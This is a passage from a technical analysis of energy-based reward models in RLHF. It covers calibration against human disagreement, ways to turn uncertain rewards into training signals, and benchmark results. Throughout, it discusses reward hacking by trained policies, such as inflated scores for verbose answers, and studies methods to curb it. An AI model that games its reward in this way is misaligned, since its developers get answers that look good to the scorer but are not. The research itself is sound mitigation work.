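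The flexible shape of EBRM's reward distribution would be a stronger argument for the method if EBRM made more use of it. Its training loss favours a normal distribution of fixed width, and EBRM passes only the distribution's peak to the algorithm that trains the language model. A developer who wants to penalise uncertain rewards can read the spread directly from a Bayesian head, but with EBRM they would first have to compute it from the energy function.

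## Whether the learned distribution reflects human disagreement

The spread of an EBRM curve is useful only if it tracks something a developer cares about. Lochab and Zhang say it tracks ambiguity in people's preferences, because similar embeddings have more varied rewards on open-ended prompts than on questions with a definite answer. Training adds the same amount of random noise to every reward, so on their account any difference in spread comes from the pattern of rewards across the dataset.

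### The measured widths

Lochab and Zhang took one subset from each of RewardBench's four categories and computed the variance and kurtosis of the reward distribution for the preferred responses. Kurtosis describes a distribution's shape separately from its width. It is 3 for a normal distribution, higher for one with a sharper peak and heavier tails, and lower for a flatter one.

| Category | Subset | Pairs | Mean variance | Standard deviation of the variance | Mean kurtosis |
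|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval-Easy | 100 | 3.14 | 1.33 | 2.56 |
| Chat-hard | LLMBar-Adver-Neighbor | 134 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 3.90 |
| Safety | Refusals-Offensive | 100 | 1.86 | 0.82 | 3.15 |
| Reasoning | HEP-js (JavaScript code) | 164 | 1.58 | 0.24 | 3.34 |

The differences are too large to be due to chance, since the standard error is about 0.13 for the chat average and about 0.02 for the reasoning average. The order also fits the prediction, since chat has the widest and flattest curves.

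But nobody measured disagreement on these responses, and the categories are a poor proxy for it. AlpacaEval-Easy compares a strong model's answers with a much weaker model's, and few people would disagree about which is better. They might still score the strong answer differently, so wide curves in this category could still reflect disagreement. Width also doesn't indicate whether the ranking is right. The curves are narrowest in chat-hard, where EBRM ranks only about 36% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

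### Why some curves are wider than others

Lochab and Zhang don't say so, but their definitions imply that a perfectly fitted EBRM would give every response a normal curve with the same variance, $\beta\sigma^2 \approx 1.23$. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) proves that the ranking form of the loss, which EBRM uses, is consistent, meaning that the estimate converges to the true distribution with enough data and a flexible enough network. Better training should thus shrink the differences in the table.

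The developer also chooses the common width. Lochab and Zhang tried values of the noise parameter $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and chose 0.1 for its accuracy on RewardBench. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 would make the ideal variance 6.13 without any change in people's preferences.

Differences in width must then come from imperfect fit, including smoothing across similar embeddings. Suppose the network can't tell the responses in some group apart. With many negatives, as in EBRM, the loss behaves much like maximum likelihood, and the best single curve for the group is the average of the members' ideal curves. Its variance is

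$$\beta\sigma^2 + \text{variance of the base rewards within the group}.$$

On this account, chat's average variance of 3.14 would mean that the network blurs together responses whose base rewards have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The corresponding figures are 0.8 for safety and 0.6 for reasoning. The account doesn't explain chat-hard, whose average is below the minimum of 1.23, so many of its curves must be much narrower than that. Smoothing can only widen a curve, so the narrow curves must have another cause, perhaps errors of fit or a limited range of rewards in the variance calculation.

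Smoothing may still be informative, even though it is a by-product of imperfect training and a perfect fit would remove it. This is the best reply available to Lochab and Zhang. If embeddings group responses roughly as a reader would, then widely varying base rewards within a group mean that small changes in a response move its score a lot, so it would be reasonable to doubt any one of those scores.

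I would expect that signal to track something other than disagreement, however, for two reasons.

 

Because $r = \phi^\top e$, the reward changes at the same rate everywhere in embedding space, and two nearby embeddings can't have very different rewards. Smoothing can therefore widen the curves only where the network smooths over longer distances, which probably happens where training examples are sparse. A wide curve would then indicate uncertainty from a lack of data.

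In the base model, disagreement also appears as a small gap between rewards. A 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.41, and a 95/5 split gives a gap of 2.94. If the network blurred the two responses of a pair together, the formula above would give a variance of 1.27 for the contested pair and 3.39 for the one-sided pair, so the curve would be wider where people agree. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry models also had smaller gaps when they learned from split votes than when they learned from majority votes.

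Very little human disagreement reached the training data. The labels in the main experiments came from AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model rather than from human raters. That model was built to predict human preferences, and it may well have given similar scores to the two responses in a contested pair, but the labels record only which response won, not by how much. EBRM's filter then drops pairs where the base model conflicts with the label, and these probably include many close calls. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on soft labels from people match human uncertainty notably better than models trained on synthetic labels.

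### Preference probabilities from two curves

To compare EBRM with people's votes, one needs the probability that people prefer one response to another. If the two rewards are independent, numerical integration gives it from their curves:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int p(r \mid e_1)\, F(r \mid e_2)\, dr,$$

where $F(r \mid e_2)$ is the probability that the second response's reward is below $r$. On a grid of, say, 500 rewards, a program would multiply each of the first response's probabilities by the running total of the second's and add up the products.

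The table below gives the result for normal curves of equal width whose peaks are a given distance apart, next to the Bradley-Terry probability for the same gap.

| Gap between peaks | Bradley-Terry | Ideal variance, 1.23 | Average chat variance, 3.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 74% | 66% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 88% |

With Lochab and Zhang's settings, a perfectly fitted EBRM would give nearly the same probabilities as the base model. Any gain in calibration would have to come from revised peaks or from widths that differ from the ideal. Such gains are possible, but Lochab and Zhang do not report EBRM's calibration error.

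Sampling is another way to get the probability. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained a network that turns random noise into a reward over several steps, so that repeated runs produce samples from a distribution of any shape. They estimated the preference probability as the share of samples in which one response's reward exceeded the other's. Accuracy was 80.8% on all the helpfulness comparisons and 88.1% after they removed the 30% with probabilities closest to 50%. But a small gap between two scalar rewards also indicates a close comparison, so the gain may not come from the shape of the distributions.

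Treating the scores of two responses as independent is a strong assumption. For example, a joke might have two versions, the second slightly better. Half of people like this kind of joke and would score the versions 2 and 2.1, while the other half would score them $-2$ and $-1.9$. Everyone prefers the second version, but independent draws from the two distributions favour it only 75% of the time, because separate distributions contain no information about how the same person would score both responses.

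Independent curves can even produce a cycle, as in this invented example:

| Response | Possible rewards | Peak | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (60%), $-2$ (40%) | 1 | $-0.2$ |
| B | $-1$ (60%), 2 (40%) | $-1$ | 0.2 |
| C | 0 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

A beats C 60% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and B beats A 64% of the time. Independent normal distributions can't produce this cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. EBRM's flexible curves can come arbitrarily close to the distributions in the table, but EBRM returns only the peak of each curve, and no method that returns one score per response can represent a cycle. The peaks rank A first and B last, although B usually beats A.

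That matters only if people's preferences are cyclic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that they can be, and give each response a vector instead of a score. The log-odds that one response beats another are an antisymmetric product of their vectors, which changes sign when the responses are swapped. For example, if three responses have vectors of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, each beats the next 70% of the time. On test data with cyclic preferences, this model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. The vector model learned the cycles from comparisons, whereas a cycle between EBRM curves would result from assuming independence.

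### Results from data with several raters

Some researchers have compared reward models with the votes of several people on the same responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, and three to five people rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences.

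More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, so they are hard to dismiss as mistakes. A fifth of the disagreements examined in MultiPref concerned two different ways of refusing a request. We therefore can't assume that people agree about safety, and the narrower safety curves in EBRM need direct comparison with human votes.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen other pair. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

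| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on who won | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained also on ties and strength of preference | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The scalar models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every rater's label. The distributional models did better, especially those that learned from ties and strength of preference as well as which response won. This extra information also raised how often the mean-variance model picked the preferred response in MultiPref, from 53% to 66%.

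The scores are low partly because the data are limited. If 80% of people prefer one response, four random raters will all agree 41% of the time, so many contested pairs look unanimous and even a perfect model would score below 1.

*Diffusion Reward Models* contains the closest existing test to the one EBRM needs. Wang and colleagues compared their model's draws with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance (how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other) was 0.80 on the five-point scale. Predicting the overall distribution of ratings for every response gave 1.03, so the model had learned something about individual responses. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the overall distribution did slightly better on the paper's other two measures.

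For helpfulness, the draws also fell into separate clusters more often when raters disagreed. This happened for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But false alarms were frequent, since more than a third of the responses on which raters nearly agreed still got a distribution with several clusters. The sampling procedure also deliberately exaggerates the text's influence on each draw, which may distort the distribution's shape.

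This result supports learned reward distributions in general more than it supports EBRM. The model in these comparisons was trained on explicit ratings of up to 19 attributes per response. Wang and colleagues trained another version on preference pairs alone, using made-up target rewards a fixed distance apart, but the comparison with human ratings did not include it.

Preference pairs alone don't determine the width of the reward distribution, even in a model designed to learn it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that when rewards are normally distributed, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. The paper resolves this by also asking whether each response clears a low threshold and a high one. For example, if the thresholds are $-1$ and $1$ and a response clears them with probabilities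 of 84% and 50%, its reward distribution must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.

One such model, trained on MultiPref with thresholds from an AI judge, had a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.167 on RewardBench, compared with 0.209 for Bradley-Terry and 0.201 for a normal model without thresholds. On a benchmark of human preferences, the scores were almost equal, at 0.239, 0.236 and 0.242 respectively. Both benchmarks record one winner per pair, so neither directly tests whether the learned distribution matches human disagreement. The judge also gave each response a single score, so the learned variance may partly reflect how hard that score was to predict.

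In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call a set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if the share of functions that prefer a response matches the share of people who do. Each function scores every response, so both scores in a comparison come from one point of view, which avoids the independence problem in the joke example. They built sets of eight models on four datasets, adding each model to correct the remaining error. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always picks the majority's favourite. This baseline is easy to beat because it can predict only that 0% or 100% of people prefer a response, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60%.

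### A test for EBRM

None of these studies includes EBRM, but their data would allow a fair test. A developer would train a base model and its energy network on human labels from part of MultiPref. For each remaining pair, they would then compute the probability that the first response is preferred by integrating over the learned reward distributions. The Brier score would compare each probability with the share of the four raters who chose the first response.

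Four raters give a noisy estimate of that share. Halpern and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated model has some squared error on such data. With four raters and an evenly split population, this error averages 0.0625. With $n$ raters and an observed share $\hat p$, subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ from each squared error removes it on average. More raters would be better, but *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most datasets have too few per pair for reliable probabilities. It uses labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash instead, which would not be suitable for testing whether a model reflects human disagreement.

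The comparison also needs simple controls. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticises earlier work for testing soft labels without a systematic comparison with label smoothing, which moves every training label towards an even split by the same amount and needs no extra annotation. The equivalent control for EBRM would keep the peak of each response's reward distribution but give every distribution the same width, chosen on separate data. If EBRM's own widths predicted the votes no better than this constant width, they would add no information about disagreement. The comparison should also include the base model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, rescaled by one fitted number, to show whether the energy network helps at all.

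HelpSteer2 allows a more direct check, because its raters scored each response separately. Researchers could test whether the variance of a response's curve predicts the variance of its ratings among responses of similar length and base reward. Without that restriction, wide curves might simply reflect long answers or unusually high scores. The whole analysis would require few resources, since both datasets are public and Lochab and Zhang's energy network took less than eight minutes to train.

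## How an uncertain reward should enter training

Policy optimisation needs one number for each response, so a method that learns a distribution over rewards has to reduce it to a single reward. EBRM uses the distribution's peak, which equals the mean if the distribution is symmetric with one peak. The choice between peak and mean matters when the distribution is lopsided or has two peaks, and the main advantage of an energy function over a normal distribution is that it can represent such shapes.

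Suppose response A has a reward of 2 with probability 0.8 and $-4$ with probability 0.2, while response B certainly has a reward of 1. A has the higher peak, or most likely reward, by 2 to 1, but the lower mean, at $0.8\times 2 - 0.2\times 4 = 0.8$. A's peak would still be 2 if the bad outcome were $-400$, so a policy trained on peaks ignores how bad the less likely outcome is.

A developer who trusts the reward distribution and wants the highest average reward should use the mean reward for each response. The training objective is an average reward minus a KL penalty, and averaging over the policy's responses and each response's possible rewards gives the same result as first replacing each reward with its mean. No similar argument supports using the peak of the distribution. The reasons to use a value below the mean are aversion to risk and distrust of the distribution.

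### An optimistic and a pessimistic effective reward

Hahami and colleagues derived two formulas for the effective reward, one above the mean and one below it. The optimistic formula extends the Bayesian reading of policy optimisation, in which the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a prior over responses and the reward is evidence. Shift all rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1, and one can treat it as the probability that a response with reward $r$ is "optimal". If the reward is uncertain, the probability of being optimal is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reward distribution $p$, and Bayes' rule gives

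$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The best policy for an ordinary reward is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Matching the two expressions gives

$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{opt}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The exponential gives high rewards extra weight, so this value is never below the mean. Uncertainty raises it, but to prevent reward hacking, uncertainty should lower it.

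For the pessimistic formula, imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$ but pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{rob}} = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

Let $Q^*$ be $p$ multiplied by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. The expression in braces then equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. Only the first term depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$, so

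$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{rob}} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

With $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the probability of A's bad outcome from 20% to 99%. This lowers A's mean to $-3.94$ at a cost of 1.54, which makes the pessimistic value $-2.40$. B has no uncertainty for the adversary to exploit, so its value stays at 1. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the four rules lead to quite different policies:

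| Effective reward | A | B | How often the best policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Optimistic | 1.78 | 1 | 69% |
| Mean | 0.8 | 1 | 45% |
| Pessimistic | $-2.40$ | 1 | 3% |

In this example, EBRM's rule favours A even more than the optimistic formula does.

Optimism about uncertain rewards can be useful when people keep labelling new responses. *RewardUQ* lists studies that give responses with uncertain rewards a bonus during training, so that the policy explores them and new labels can correct the reward model. This correction does not happen if the reward model stays fixed.

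### How the older rules follow

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the pessimistic value is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ and the optimistic value is exactly $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

For other distributions, the pessimistic value is a series that begins with the same two terms and continues with corrections for skewness and heavy tails:

$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

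where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean.

The three ways of combining an ensemble's scores all follow from this formula. As $\beta$ grows, every term after $\mu$ shrinks to zero, leaving the mean. When $\beta$ is very small, the lowest score dominates the average of the exponentials. With $k$ members and a single lowest score, the result approaches that score plus $\beta\log k$, which goes to zero with $\beta$ and leaves the worst-case rule. Keeping only the first two terms of the formula gives the variance penalty, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

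Hahami and colleagues present this value of $\lambda$ as a principled default that spares developers from tuning it. The default works well only when the spread is small compared with $\beta$, as response A illustrates:

| $\beta$ | Exact pessimistic value of A | Mean minus variance over $2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 1 | $-2.40$ | $-2.08$ |
| 0.5 | $-3.20$ | $-4.96$ |
| 0.1 | $-3.84$ | $-28.0$ |

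In the last two rows, the approximation is below $-4$, the worst reward A could have. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with an ensemble of ten. Adding the skewness term doesn't fix this failure. At $\beta = 1$, it moves the estimate from $-2.08$ to $-5.54$, further from the exact value.

Language model training usually uses values of $\beta$ at the low end of this table. When Lochab and Zhang trained policies against ensembles for comparison, they set the variance penalty's $\lambda$ to 0.1. One of their KL weights was also 0.1, and the default $\lambda$ for that weight would be 5, fifty times the value they used.

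However, the two uses of $\beta$ need not share a value. One sets the penalty for moving the policy away from the starting model, and the other penalizes the adversary for distorting the reward distribution. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity and allow for a separate multiplier. That multiplier is a free parameter, so the derivation explains what $\lambda$ means, but $\lambda$ still has to be chosen.

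### Reading these values off an energy curve

EBRM could supply any of these numbers. A program would evaluate $f(e,r)$ at a few hundred evenly spaced rewards and compute

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_r r\,e^{f(e,r)}}{\sum_r e^{f(e,r)}}, \qquad \tilde r_{\mathrm{rob}} = -\beta\log\frac{\sum_r e^{f(e,r) - r/\beta}}{\sum_r e^{f(e,r)}}.$$

The adversary's distortion amounts to subtracting $r/\beta$ from $f$. The small network can process all the grid points in one batch, which could be faster than EBRM's step-by-step search.

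Nobody seems to have trained a policy this way. Lochab and Zhang computed the variance and kurtosis of some curves, but only to analyse them, and Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments.

One obstacle is that EBRM's $f$ approaches a constant at very high and very low rewards instead of continuing to fall. This happens because the hidden layers of its energy network use the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs. Over an unlimited range, the partition function would therefore be infinite. Sums over a finite grid are finite, but they can depend heavily on where the grid ends.

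For example, if $e^f$ is a normal curve with a peak at 3 and a variance of 1.23, except that it never falls below a thousandth of its peak value, the mean is 2.98 on a grid from $-10$ to 10 and 2.96 on a grid from $-20$ to 20. The pessimistic value with $\beta=1$ is $-2.08$ on the first grid and $-12.06$ on the second, but would be 2.39 without the floor. A tail with about 1% of the probability therefore determines the pessimistic value, although training drew hardly any noise values there and $f$ is mostly extrapolation.

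The mean is therefore the safer first replacement for the peak. A cautious developer could use a low quantile, which such a thin tail barely changes. Hahami and colleagues also recommend quantile-based pessimism when a distribution has heavy tails.

### Reweighting uncertain responses in GRPO

Another way to use the spread is to leave the reward alone and let uncertain rewards count for less in each update. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose such a method, called UARM, for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is an alternative to PPO that doesn't need a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them, and gives each response an advantage,

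$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to their size.

One inflated reward can distort the advantages of a whole group of answers. In an example by Pan and colleagues, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The four answers in the group average 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of $-0.15$ and the long one gets 1.66.

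UARM's reward model predicts a set of quantiles instead of one score, and the median serves as the reward. Conformal prediction, a method for making intervals contain the true value at a chosen rate, sets the width of an interval around the median. The developer holds out 20% of the training data and, for each held-out response, counts how many gaps between neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to include the actual rating. The count that is enough for 90% of these responses is used for all later ones. With 1,000 held-out responses, it would be the 901st smallest count.

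UARM converts the interval's width into a noise variance $s_i^2$ for each response. It subtracts the group's average noise variance from $\sigma^2$ to estimate the variance $v$ of the true rewards, and changes the advantage to

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{v}{v + s_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

Suppose that in the group above the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the long answer and 1 for the other three. The group's variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is 25.75, which leaves $v \approx 18$. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.4, which weakens the push towards this bad answer, as intended. But the good answer's advantage stays negative, going from $-0.15$ to about $-0.22$, because the formula still compares it with the unweighted mean of 9. Training therefore still pushes the policy away from the good answer. Giving uncertain rewards less weight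 in the mean would be an obvious remedy.

If the long answer's noise were larger still, the average noise would exceed the group's variance. UARM would then set $v$ to almost zero and all four advantages would nearly vanish, so the policy would learn almost nothing from that prompt. This could happen more often than it should because the formula overestimates the noise. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but under a normal distribution that width is 3.29 standard deviations. This doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the noise variance.

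Reweighting also treats poor responses differently from pessimism. A pessimistic reward pushes the policy away from any uncertain response. UARM shrinks the advantages of uncertain responses, whether positive or negative, so it weakens the penalty on those that scored below the mean.

Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three datasets with numerical ratings. They ranked the test responses by estimated uncertainty and measured accuracy on the most certain half, using $R^2$, the share of the variance in ratings that the predictions explain:

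| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best alternative | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

These intervals identify the more reliable predictions, though they only narrowly outperform the best alternative on two of the datasets. In the paper's abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking and better alignment, but their experiments include no policy training, and they leave broader tests of it to future work. They acknowledge that the intervals may become less reliable as the policy changes. The 90% guarantee holds only for responses that resemble the held-out data, and a policy that has begun to exploit the reward model no longer produces such responses.

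### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train policies, although not language models. The agents moved through small grids or controlled simulated walking robots. For each action in a grid, five estimators predicted the total future reward, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s_m$. Three simulated annotators also rated the action, and the standard deviation of their ratings was $s_h$. The agent chose actions by the discounted score

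$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(a\,s_m + b\,s_h)},$$

with $\lambda = 2$ and $a = b = 0.5$. If both standard deviations are 1, the score is a third of the mean.

The largest grid had 10 by 10 squares, a goal worth 10 points and three trap squares. The traps gave 4 points but counted as failures under the true objective. In the last 100 episodes of training, a standard agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average and the discounting agent 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Three more conservative training methods did no better than the standard agent.

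An experiment on a smaller grid with one trap separated the components:

| Agent | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard | 16.2 |
| Estimates both uncertainties but doesn't discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for estimator disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

Estimating uncertainty therefore did little until the estimate affected the agent's choices. But the simulation made traps easy to detect. It made one annotator five times as noisy on trap squares as elsewhere, so disagreement between annotators marked the traps. Real annotators may agree on a flawed answer, and their disagreement would then not reveal the flaw.

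It is also unclear whether the agent learned its task or only avoided the trap. On the small grid, its true return was $-4.0$, against $-19.8$ for the standard agent. Each step reduced the return by 0.1 and an episode ended after 40 steps, so an agent that wandered without reaching the goal would also score $-4.0$. The observed return of 9.1 suggests, however, that the agent reached the goal. Singha gives the gap between the observed and true returns as 3.2, although the two averages differ by 13.1. Raising $\lambda$ above 10 caused the opposite problem to reward hacking, in which the agent explored less and earned lower returns.

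The formula would need changes to work with an ordinary reward model. Division moves a negative score towards zero, so uncertainty makes a bad response look better. Suppose one response has a mean reward of 3 and a divisor of 2, and another has a certain reward of 2. Their scores are 1.5 and 2, so the certain response ranks higher. Subtracting 5 from both rewards makes no difference in a Bradley-Terry model, but it changes these scores to $-1$ and $-3$, so the uncertain response ranks higher. About 40% of the rewards from EBRM's base model would be negative if they are roughly normally distributed. Subtracting a penalty, as in the pessimistic formula, avoids the problem.

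### Which uncertainty to penalise

All of these methods depend on a well-calibrated spread. Hahami and colleagues state as a precondition that the variance must track the reward model's epistemic uncertainty, because pessimism protects only against errors that the distribution already reflects. The adversary in their derivation is penalized for departing from $p$, so it barely lowers the reward of a hacked response whose distribution is narrow and centered on an inflated value.

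Some errors in the spread are harmless. The best policy depends only on how responses to the same prompt compare, so an equal penalty on all of them cancels out. An ideally fitted EBRM would have the same variance everywhere, so subtracting a variance penalty would change nothing. Wider curves for chat prompts than for coding prompts would also make no difference. The penalty matters when width varies among responses to one prompt, but Lochab and Zhang reported widths for only one preferred response per prompt. The variances of their chat curves had a standard deviation of 1.33. If half of that spread occurred between answers to the same prompt, the default penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ would differ by about 3.3 points between answers, more than the standard deviation of the base rewards (2.31). The policy would then learn mainly to favor responses with narrow curves.

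The spread should also measure uncertainty that more labels could reduce, more than disagreement among people. Suppose everybody would agree on A's reward, but the existing labels leave it unclear whether that reward is 2 or $-4$. Then it makes sense to avoid A until someone collects more labels. If instead 80% of people value A at 2 and 20% value it at $-4$, more labels won't resolve the disagreement, and the pessimistic value of $-2.40$ gives the minority something close to a veto. That may be right when the answer is dangerous, but not when it is a joke. Setting the minority's influence means deciding whose preferences count, and a coefficient taken from the KL penalty is a poor basis for that decision.

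Some methods make it possible to separate disagreement among people from uncertainty in the reward model itself. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) measures the first with a learned variance and the second by how much several such models differ, so a developer could penalise only the second. Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) models disagreement among people, so training on its lower quantiles penalises that disagreement. Singha's formula adds both kinds of uncertainty with equal weight, and EBRM's curve can't separate them.

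### The risk of rejecting good but unusual answers

A policy improves by producing answers that its starting model rarely gave, but the reward model has the least data on those answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that methods that keep the whole distribution of responses close to the starting model rule out better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their own method penalises individual responses instead. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then use its error on a new response as a measure of uncertainty and subtract it from the reward.

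They tested this with best-of-$n$ selection from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with up to 512 responses per question. The small network trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any $n$, then the accuracy at 512:

| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
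| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced reward hacking, but on two of the three tests, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best. The reward model evidently predicted correctness poorly on those two tests, and a typical response was more likely to be correct. This doesn't settle the objection, because the test questions have a single correct answer and originality doesn't help, whereas the most typical response is seldom the best when the task is to write a poem or propose a research idea.

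*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea during training by penalizing responses whose features lie far from those of the starting model's responses. The paper derives this penalty from a worst-case assumption about the reward model's final weights, which lowers the reward most in directions that the starting model's responses seldom cover. Because the penalty depends only on distance, a good answer in such a direction is penalized as much as a hacked one equally far away.

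Too much caution about an uncertain reward can therefore make the policy worse. In Lochab and Zhang's PPO runs, training on an ensemble's mean score led to better policies than training on its worst-case or variance-penalized score, and they suggest that overly conservative rewards may hinder learning. Coste and colleagues had found the two more cautious scores better at limiting reward hacking in a very similar setting, so the right amount of caution still has to be measured for each reward model.

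## Whether energy refinement improves ranking and delays reward hacking

Lochab and Zhang used public benchmarks to measure how often EBRM gives the better of two responses a higher score. They also trained a language model on EBRM's scores and watched for reward hacking. EBRM did better than its base model in both tests, but the size of the gain varies widely with the base model. The source of the gain is also unclear, because a perfectly fitted EBRM would rank responses the same way as its base model.

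### Ranking with the 44-million-parameter model

The Reward Model Benchmark (RMB) covers 49 kinds of real-world task, divided into harmlessness and helpfulness. In its pairwise test, a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In its best-of-$n$ test, the model has to score the best response in a list above all the others, so guessing succeeds a third of the time with three responses and a quarter of the time with four.

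| Method | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-$n$ | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-$n$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.14 | 36.75 | 48.64 | 33.11 | 42.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 52.41 | 35.48 | 48.29 | 31.39 | 41.89 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 53.48 | 36.59 | 45.41 | 28.95 | 41.11 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 52.86 | 35.50 | 47.15 | 30.94 | 41.61 |
| EBRM | 58.11 | 39.39 | 52.97 | 33.44 | 45.98 |

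The largest gain, 5.97 points on harmlessness pairs, is too big to be an accident of which pairs are in the test. With 7,064 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The 4.33-point gain on 10,067 helpfulness pairs is equally reliable. The 0.33-point gain on helpfulness best-of-$n$ is well within chance variation.

However, the base model's accuracy is close to chance on both kinds of pair, and slightly below chance on helpfulness. EBRM therefore raised accuracy from about chance to only a little above it. The ensembles are also weak baselines here, since all three have a lower average than the single base model.

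RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories. The gains there are smaller and less even:

| Category | Pairs | Base model | Ensemble, mean | EBRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 81.01 | 82.96 | 78.21 |
| Chat-hard | 456 | 31.03 | 31.69 | 35.53 |
| Safety | 740 | 40.89 | 41.12 | 42.43 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 67.47 | 64.45 | 68.47 |
| Average | | 55.10 | 55.06 | 56.16 |

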